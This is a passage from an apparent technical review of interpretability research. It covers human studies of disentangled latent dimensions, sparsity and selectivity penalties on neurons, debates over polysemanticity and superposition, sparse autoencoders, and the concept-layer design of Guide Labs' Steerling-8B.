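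The results varied widely between people, so the advantage of the unlabelled β-TCVAE is only suggestive. The labelled model's lead over the plain autoencoder is more convincing, and it remained with ten dimensions (71 per cent against 35). If anything, these figures understate the lead, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched no targets, and kept only 42 per cent of participants for the ten-dimensional autoencoder but 88 per cent for the labelled model.

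Much of the labelled model's advantage probably came from its labels rather than the independence penalty. Ten students thought aloud while trying a plain autoencoder, a β-TCVAE and the labelled version, and all ten mentioned being able to choose the digit. They could also write a name beside each slider. Those who worked with five dimensions called the labelled dimension "number", "digit" or "class", and several independently described another as rotation. For the unlabelled β-TCVAE, they wrote names such as "6-7" and "3-5-blob", which suggest that those sliders changed the digit itself. Few could name anything in the plain autoencoder.

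People can also understand a dimension without having a word for it. One student could tell what some β-TCVAE sliders did but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it." A test that only counts matching names would miss this understanding.

### Naming changes in faces

For *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues asked 300 people to label 11 dimensions of a β-VAE trained on 2,100 photographs of faces. For each dimension, participants saw traversals of two faces and chose from 17 options, such as "age", "smiling" and "none of the above". On average, 32.1 per cent chose the most popular label, against 11.8 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was 70.5 per cent for the clearest dimension and 10.9 per cent for the least clear, which is no better than chance.

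The dimensions therefore mean something to people, but on average about two-thirds of participants chose a label other than the most popular one. Participants also had an easier task than free naming, because they chose from a list of facial attributes. Higgins and colleagues had limited this list to the attributes that six pilot participants used when matching the traversals to a longer list. Some of the disagreement is harmless, such as the split between "hair length" and "hair density". The split between "gender" and "hair length" is more worrying, because the dimension may have changed both.

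Agreement was higher in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (2024), where Soulos and Isik labelled a FactorVAE they had trained on photographs of celebrities. They judged each of its 24 dimensions from traversals of 15 faces. They agreed on labels for 14 dimensions, and one of them could label two more. The other eight seemed to mix several changes or had no clear meaning. But three dimensions were called "hair", two were called "background", and another was called "lighting/face width", so a label did not always identify a single dimension or a single factor. Researchers who trained a model may be better than strangers at spotting its patterns, but they are also less independent judges.

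People disagree even about what kind of property a dimension represents. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports ratings from 432 people, who judged whether dimensions of vision models were visual, semantic, both or neither. On average, a rater agreed with the majority on 65 per cent of trials. The majority labels from two random halves of the raters matched only 57 per cent of the time.

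Ratings of how clear an explanation seems also do not show whether people recognise what a dimension stands for, because an explanation can seem clear to someone who has misunderstood what the dimension does. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), beginners rated the comprehensibility of explanations of a variational autoencoder system at an average of 4.08 out of 5, and experts rated it at 3.75.

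*GANravel* (2023) lets users separate the directions in a generative adversarial network themselves. One participant separated age from gender and then worked on more local features. This is a sensible way to match a model to one person's concepts, but participants rated their own success, so the study does not show whether anyone else would recognise the directions.

### Neurons in monkeys

Higgins and colleagues labelled the face dimensions as part of a comparison with the brain. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of two macaques' brains, made while the animals viewed the same 2,100 faces. For each neuron, they fitted a lasso to predict its firing rate from a model's units. The neuron's score is high if one unit receives nearly all the weight. This score is much like DCI completeness, with neurons in place of factors.

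Higgins and colleagues used a disentanglement score that needs no labels to select 51 of 400 β-VAEs. These models matched single neurons better than ordinary autoencoders, principal and independent component analysis, face classifiers and a largely handcrafted face model did. They also matched the full set of neurons about as well as small groups of real neurons did. When the researchers replaced the neurons with random weighted sums of them, the match scores fell sharply. Across all 400 β-VAEs, the disentanglement score correlated at 0.96 with how well a model matched the neurons.

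This is good evidence that the β-VAE's axes are not arbitrary, because it was trained without the recordings and the match depended on individual neurons. But a single β-VAE dimension explained more than half as much of the response as all 50 units of the handcrafted model for only about 10 per cent of the neurons. Soulos and Isik note that only "a handful" of the neurons matched a single dimension closely. In their own brain scans of four people, several dimensions predicted activity in each face-selective region. These scans may be too coarse to reveal any one-to-one matches, since each measurement combines the activity of many neurons.

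The comparison does not show that monkeys, or people, have a concept for each dimension. Names such as "gender" come from the 300 people who looked at traversals, and a neuron could match a dimension whose meaning people cannot agree on. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that neurons that closely matched a β-VAE unit tended to score higher on interpretability. However, the score came from a simulated observer that used a measure of image similarity, so whether people find these neurons easier to interpret still needs to be tested.

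### Judging a dimension by a few traversals

In many papers on disentanglement, researchers judge the dimensions by looking at traversals and do not run a user study. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* gives the usual rule that a dimension is well disentangled if its traversal changes only one meaningful factor. Looking at traversals can reveal faults that a score misses. In *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), every model had an almost perfect BetaVAE score on dSprites, but the traversals suggested that only about two of the five factors were learned well. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), a person inspects dimensions that correlate with a class label. In one example, a single dimension changed both position and the appearance of the lungs.

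A traversal can provide strong evidence against a simple label by showing a second change, but it provides much weaker evidence for the label if it shows only one, because the effect may depend on the starting image. In Soulos and Isik's model, the "smile" dimension sometimes added sunglasses, probably because celebrities photographed in sunglasses tend to be smiling. If a side effect like this appeared on one face in ten, there would be a 73 per cent chance that three randomly chosen traversals didn't show it, and a 21 per cent chance that 15 didn't. The risk of missing it is greater if researchers pick the clearest examples to publish.

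Layout can also mislead viewers. Ross and colleagues showed people an image and asked whether one of its dimensions was low, medium or high, guided by either traversals or groups of example images. People who used traversals judged vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. Rotation was hard because its lowest and highest values look alike.

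This task did not reliably separate good models from bad ones. On Sinelines, participants shown the groups of examples were right 81 per cent of the time for the plain autoencoder but only 65 per cent for the true factors. The autoencoder's examples at each extreme looked so similar that people could match them by eye, without understanding the dimension. The sliders worked better, probably because participants could try a dimension from many starting points and combine it with others. But they require a decoder, and a model with hundreds of dimensions would overwhelm most users.

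Without a decoder, researchers can show people images with different values on a dimension. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), 12 people gave up to five labels for each dimension of a network after seeing a grid of 30 images, arranged in rows from high to low importance. Such images avoid the decoder's errors, but they usually differ in many ways at once. If every image in the top row shows an airplane against the sky, viewers cannot tell whether the dimension stands for airplanes or sky.

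## Sparsity and selectivity penalties on ordinary neurons

Most networks have thousands of ordinary neurons, with no short code to traverse and no layer of labelled concepts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried to prevent this during training by constraining the neurons' activations or the weights between them. By late 2026, others were arguing that the problem had been exaggerated.

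### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron comes from the image classifier InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, and only 5,203 (1.7 per cent) captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity.

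The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons have to store three features, A, B and C. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read A, a later layer takes the first neuron's value and treats anything negative as zero. It gets 1 when only A is present and 0 when only B or C is, so the reading is exact when features occur one at a time. If A and B occur together, each reads as 0.5. The network can store a third feature this way but makes errors when features coincide, which is worthwhile if they rarely do. In this arrangement, the first neuron responds to all three features.

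A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. The rotated rectangle coordinates each mix width with height, even though there are two coordinates for two factors. A penalty can undo such a rotation without losing any features. But if a layer holds more features than neurons, giving each neuron one feature means dropping some features or adding neurons.

### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

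One simple idea is to reward each neuron for responding to a single class of image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used a selectivity index that compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average on all the other classes, μ_rest:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added it to the training loss of convolutional image classifiers:

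cost = classification loss − α × average SI

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. Earlier researchers had mostly switched off single units in trained networks, with conflicting results. That method can miss a property that several units share, because the remaining units compensate for the one switched off. It also cannot show whether the network needed to learn the property.

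Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network and dataset tested, even when selectivity increased only slightly. Penalising it was often harmless. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2 per cent. In ResNet20, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent.

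Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from individual neurons to weighted combinations of them. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that these were less selective too, so the penalty had suppressed selectivity in general.

The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with hardly any class-selective units. It is weaker evidence about readability, because the index doesn't measure how easy a unit is to name. A unit that responds fully to two unrelated CIFAR10 classes, such as cats and trucks, and to nothing else has μ_max = 1 and μ_rest = 1/9, so its index is 0.8. A fur detector that responds fully to the four classes of furry animals (cats, deer, dogs and horses) has an index of only 0.5, though it is much easier to name. A reward for selectivity would favour the first unit. It may reduce accuracy partly because it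 discourages features that several classes share.

### Softmax linear units

Anthropic's *softmax linear unit*, published in June 2022, needs no classes. It replaces the activation function of a language model's neurons with

output = x × softmax(x),

where x is the vector of inputs to a layer's neurons, and softmax turns it into positive shares that sum to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. Each neuron's output therefore depends on how its input compares with its neighbours'.

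If a feature gives a layer of four neurons the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's share is 0.95 and its output is 3.79. If the network instead spreads the feature evenly, the inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, but each neuron's share is 0.25 and its output is 0.5. Spreading the feature weakens it by nearly three-quarters, so training favours putting important features on single neurons. The summary on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the change increased the fraction of neurons that appear to match concepts people understand.

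However, softmax linear units alone made the model much worse at predicting text, and Anthropic recovered the performance by adding a normalisation step after them. Normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so it can amplify a faint pattern spread over many neurons. Anthropic's researchers took this as evidence for superposition. In their interpretation, the new units made some features easier to read but hid others in small activations. Counting readable neurons would therefore measure the improvement but not the features that had become harder to find.

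### Removing most of the weights

A feature is harder to spread across neurons if each neuron has few connections. Suppose the inputs are width and height. Two neurons that each read one input need two weights in total, while two neurons that read rotated coordinates, each a mix of width and height, need four, so a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours the unrotated pair. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which nearly all weights are zero. (A *transformer*, the usual architecture of language models, alternates between *attention* layers, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons.)

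They used a hard limit instead of a penalty. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also required about three-quarters of the activations to be zero.

The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest *circuit* (a set of neurons and other elements, and the connections between them) that could still do the task with every other element held at its average value. At the same accuracy, the sparse models' circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model did not duplicate the circuit's function.

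One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two stages:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

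Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average leads the model to use two. Two open brackets among ten symbols average 0.2, but two among forty average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket. Even the complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure is a much harder test of an explanation than accounting for behaviour already observed.

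The evidence about what individual neurons mean is narrower. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. When they checked the quotation circuit's neurons on the whole training distribution, only some had a single meaning. The task uses only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network.

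Sparsity also reduces capability. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between their layers, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. The results are preliminary. A follow-up by Drori in 2026 recovered some of the lost capability by leaving the final output layer dense.

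### Can people read a single weight?

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one short description could say when a weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero, found the places where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules to describe those places, such as "after an opening quotation mark". They then tested each rule with two measures:

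- *Recovery* is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule applies.
- *Inverse* is the share that disappears when it is restored only where the rule does not apply.

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.8. A rule may apply to at most half of the text, because the rule "always" would otherwise get a perfect score for every weight.

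The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. A weight is "reliable" if its average score over ten further samples of text was clearly high enough.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

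The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. Sparsity raised the share of reliably readable weights about sixfold. The drop from the first column to the last also shows that descriptions can look successful until someone tests them on new text. For the dense models, almost all the apparent successes disappeared. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

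### When saving energy separates the factors

Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives when these two constraints make each neuron carry a single factor. The theory concerns a linear autoencoder that must reproduce its input factors exactly while minimising the average squared activity of its neurons plus a penalty on the weights.

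Consider two uncorrelated factors, s₁ and s₂, which both range from −1 to 1 with mean 0. A mixed neuron computes s₁ + s₂ + b, where the constant b has to be large enough to keep the activity from ever becoming negative. Its average squared activity is

variance of s₁ + variance of s₂ + b².

The penalty for two separate neurons, s₁ + b₁ and s₂ + b₂, is the same two variances plus b₁² + b₂², so the choice depends only on the constants. Each separate neuron needs a constant of 1, which adds 2 to the penalty in total. If both factors can be at −1 together, the mixed neuron needs b = 2, which adds 4, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. But if the data fill a diamond, as the rotated square did, the sum never falls below −1. The mixed neuron then needs only b = 1, which adds 1, so mixing has the lower penalty.

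The general theorem also allows for correlation. Measure each factor from its mean, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no farther from the mean than its highest. For two factors, the best code has one factor per neuron if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ × Cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. In the uncorrelated example, this means that the outline of the data must enclose a circle of radius 1. A square does, and would still do so with its corners slightly trimmed. A diamond does not.

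If the data include every combination of the factors' extreme values, the factors separate however strongly they are correlated. For example, large objects can usually be red, as long as the largest are sometimes the least red and the smallest are sometimes the reddest. A penalty on dependence would work against the true factors in that dataset, but an energy cost would not. The condition resembles the factorised support of Roth and colleagues, but it concerns only the extremes and comes with a proof.

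Dorrell and colleagues checked the theory with two datasets that differed by a single data point at the edge. Removing the point changed the best code from separate neurons to mixed ones. They then trained nonlinear networks on images with one bright pixel to identify which of nine regions it was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. Hidden neurons specialised in either region or position when the networks had non-negative activity and an energy cost, but not without these constraints. Removing combinations at the corners of the range caused much more mixing than adding correlations that made the two answers just as informative about each other. Removing combinations along the diagonal caused little mixing.

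The theory does not determine which description of the data is right. The diamond becomes a square when its axes are rotated by 45 degrees, and the penalty does not depend on the choice of axes, so the best neurons for the diamond encode the sum and the difference of the original factors. The theorem also assumes more neurons than factors, so it does not cover the case that superposition is supposed to explain, in which factors outnumber neurons.

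The theory gives only limited reason to expect readable neurons in ordinary networks. Many networks set negative activations to zero and penalise large weights. But in the theory, a penalty on activity separates the factors, and ordinary training seldom includes one.

### The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

Two reports from the interpretability company Goodfire nevertheless hold that neurons in modern networks are readable without any special training. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reinterprets the examples that had made superposition persuasive, some of which he had helped to find. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were when he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and data the same. Neurons in versions with less capacity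 covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron *poles* have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He attributes much of what looks polysemantic to neurons gradually extending what they detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its inputs unrelated, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

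The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata says it depends on how weak an activation must be before the analyst ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. Counting each pole separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two successes. The retrained InceptionV1 is stronger evidence because it holds size and data constant, but it shows only that architecture matters in one image network, not that superposition never occurs.

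Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supply the measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many blocks of neurons. Three results support their case:

- Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, so most of the influence comes from strong activations.
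- When they grouped a neuron's activations by the circuit involved, most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others.
- AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Activity simulated from the descriptions undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from removing a neuron.

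The 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. The description "ships" would pass the test even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*. Simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each word, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

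### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

The inputs that activate a neuron can be easy to interpret when its effect on later layers is not, or the reverse. In a transformer, a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the vector that later layers use, so an activation of 3 adds 3w and an activation of −2 adds −2w. Many different inputs may activate the neuron, but what it adds always lies along the same line.

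*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. Its example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the prediction, although it is plainly polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

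A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons respond to only one concept. The John neuron counts in favour of the finding, although someone who used it to detect religious text would get false alarms from text about password crackers. A neuron like this fails step 3 of the five-step claim because it responds to more than one factor, but its effect on the output (step 5) is easy to describe.

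The finding also depends on the tool that translates a neuron's vector into words. Shone and Dunlap used the *J-lens*, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The lens averages, over many positions in a text, how a small change at one layer affects the output. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and offers an improved version of the lens. If a neuron stands for a second concept that the lens cannot express in words, that concept could go uncounted.

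Shone and Dunlap also answer two other objections to studying neurons. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

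### Replies to the new studies

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. For each, it reports how many neurons must stay active for each word or word fragment to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In another family, Granite, the number rose only 1.4-fold.

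The original figure of 7.8 per cent for Goodfire's model leaves out one block of neurons that is always active. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, though 12 per cent are enough if all active neurons are ranked together. The correction weakens the result, but the model is still sparse. The absolute number of neurons is a bigger problem for reading a whole prediction neuron by neuron, though a circuit for one narrow behaviour can be far smaller.

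The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends only legal text to one block, the neurons there will look specialised in law whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the text with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. No one has yet run that test on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice of block depends much less on the word being processed.

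In a second reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the studies used. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail. The post gives no example of such a failure, but the results for single weights show how much a change of text can matter even within one distribution.

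Older image networks provide direct evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of their activity, and found that the components accounted for the network better and were easier to understand. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that AlexNet's neurons were much more readable than random directions, since principal components are not random directions. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet lacks the improvements that made InceptionV1 readable.

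### Features that look separate but do not change separately

Many researchers who gave up on neurons turned to *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to reproduce a finished model's activations through a much wider layer in which most values are zero. The researchers hope that each value, or *feature*, will stand for one concept. Sparse autoencoders apply a sparsity penalty after the model's own training instead of during it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features that score as separate can also be changed separately.

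One study generated sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. It trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. DCI disentanglement was high, meaning that most features predicted only one concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance.

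For each value of a concept, such as "science", Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with it and set it to five times its usual maximum. Probes on the model's last layer measured how far this moved every value of every concept. They defined

selectivity = effect on the intended value / sum of the effects on the values of other concepts.

The table compares a standard autoencoder with one that keeps only the few largest values and one trained on the differences between pairs of sentences. In these results, the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data.

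| Autoencoder | Pythia: average | Pythia: best | Gemma: average | Gemma: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Largest values only | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sentence differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

The denominator adds up several effects, so a score below 1 is not necessarily bad. A change of subject area can disturb seven values of the other three concepts. A selectivity of 0.84 would mean that these seven values each moved, on average, about 17 per cent as far as the intended one, which many users could tolerate. At 0.29, each moved about half as far as the intended one, and a user who wanted only to change the subject to science would also have changed the tone or tense.

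The features did not interfere with one another. If one feature raised the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and another raised them by 0.5, using both raised them by almost exactly 2.5. Across the tests, the sum of the features' separate effects predicted at least 98 per cent of the variation in their combined effect. Two features can therefore act independently even when each affects several concepts.

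Part of the explanation may again be the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Mueller and colleagues chose features by what they detect in the input, and they cite Arad and colleagues, who found that the features that detect a concept are almost never the ones that control it in the output. The test was also artificial in some ways. It used simple generated sentences and four concepts, and it changed features to values far outside their normal range. But simple sentences with known labels should have made separation easier.

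Nobody has yet reported the same test for the neurons that Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows call readable. Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors written by single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. To find out whether the John neuron changes only the name, someone would have to switch it on and measure what else changes.

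## A language model trained around a concept layer

Researchers usually train a model first and then name its neurons or sparse-autoencoder features. Guide Labs reversed this order for Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The company drew up a list of 33,732 named concepts, labelled the training text with them, and trained the model with a layer that expresses the model's predictions partly in terms of those concepts. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first inherently interpretable language model. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from the company, mostly from its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

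### A second channel for what the concepts miss

A concept bottleneck that classifies birds can ignore the background of a photograph, but a model that has to generate the whole photograph, or a sentence, needs information that no fixed list of concepts covers. In 2024 Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and her colleagues proposed the *concept bottleneck generative model*, which adds an unlabelled channel for the information that the labelled concepts leave out. Without a further constraint, this channel could also carry the labelled concepts, and the generator could ignore the labelled channel. An *orthogonality loss* discourages this by pushing the vectors in the two channels towards right angles to each other.

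Perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. For example, if the labelled channel contributes (s, 0) and the unlabelled channel contributes (0, s), where s is the size of an object, the two vectors are perpendicular for every image but both encode size. Steerling-8B is instead trained with a penalty on covariance, which would detect the duplication because the two coordinates rise and fall together.

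Other language models with a concept layer have been smaller, with far fewer concepts. One from 2025 used short lists of concepts made for particular tasks, such as "sport" and "business" for sorting news. Backpack language models, from 2023, give each word several *sense vectors* and predict from a weighted sum of them, but nobody names the senses in advance. Ismail and her colleagues have also built a concept layer into a model of protein sequences.

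### How the model splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. It learns by restoring words that have been hidden at random, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), filling in several at a time. For each token, 32 transformer layers compute a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes h straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B passes on a sum of three parts:

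h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the labelled part. A small network, the labelled head, gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a vector that stays fixed after training, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its score.
- û is the discovered part. The model computes it in the same way from 101,196 further concepts that have no labels.
- ε is the residual, h − k̂ − û.

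The output layer is linear, so the score for any word y (its logit) splits exactly:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the output layer's vector for that word. The labelled term splits further into one number per concept. Suppose the word is "diversify". "Investing" has a score of 0.9, and the product of its vector with W_y is 2, so it contributes 1.8. If "risk" contributes 0.6, the discovered concepts 1.1 and the residual 0.5, the logit is 4.0. Setting the "investing" score to zero, with everything else unchanged, lowers it to 2.2.

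In the final model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token, so the list of contributing concepts is short enough to read. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a user who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The largest contributions to part of the answer come from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but "Small Number Representations" is also among the top five.

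The split would be exact even if the concept scores were wrong. If the labelled head had mistakenly given "investing" a score of 0, the residual would contribute 2.3 instead of 0.5, and the logit would still be 4.0. When nobody intervenes, the three parts always add up to h, so the prediction is the same as if h went straight to the output layer. The concept layer is therefore not a bottleneck in the original sense, because it can change the output only if someone edits a score and holds the residual fixed.

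*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, true bottleneck design with no residual, so every prediction had to be built from concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent without the residual and 36 per cent with it. The company kept the residual but randomly dropped it out during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

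### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, each with a weight of 1:

1. The *language modelling loss* rewards the model for restoring the hidden words from h̄.
2. The *concept loss* compares the labelled scores with the labels.
3. The *reconstruction loss* trains the discovered part to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts that the labels mark as present. This keeps the residual small.
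4. The *independence loss* penalises covariance between the labelled part and the discovered part.

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole passage, not to single words. If k_t is a concept's score at token t, the model's probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give a combined score of 0.64. A score of 0.01 on each of 150 tokens gives 0.78, so the loss can be fairly low even if no token scores highly for the concept. The loss also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although the labels are too incomplete to establish that.

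The language modelling loss could cause concept leakage in the labelled scores. To limit this, Guide Labs replaced the predicted scores with the true labels when computing h̄, at every step at first and then half the time for the rest of the main training run. In an experiment with small models, reducing this share to zero made the concepts' vectors match their names much less well. Guide Labs still reduced it to zero in a final stage of training, which it calls mid-training, because no labels are available when the model is in use. The company says leakage can make its labels fail, for example when a "sports" score also encodes gender, but it doesn't report a leakage score.

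### What the independence loss leaves out

For a batch of B tokens, put the labelled parts k̂ in the rows of one matrix and the discovered parts û in the rows of another. Subtracting the average of each column gives Φ and Ψ. With d = 4,096 for the length of each row, the loss is

L = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖²_F / (d²(B − 1)),

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of ΨᵀΦ is B − 1 times the covariance between one coordinate of û and one coordinate of k̂.

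A minimal example has d = 1 and three tokens, for which k is −1, 0 and 1. If u = k, then ΨᵀΦ = 2 and the loss is 4/2 = 2. If u = k², the products cancel and the loss is 0, even though u is determined by k. Like DIP-VAE's covariance penalty, the loss misses this nonlinear dependence.

Guide Labs chose a linear measure because the output layer is also linear. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, since if the two parts are uncorrelated, neither part's contribution to a logit tends to rise with the other's. But the lack of correlation does not make the names more accurate, because a discovered concept can still encode a labelled one nonlinearly.

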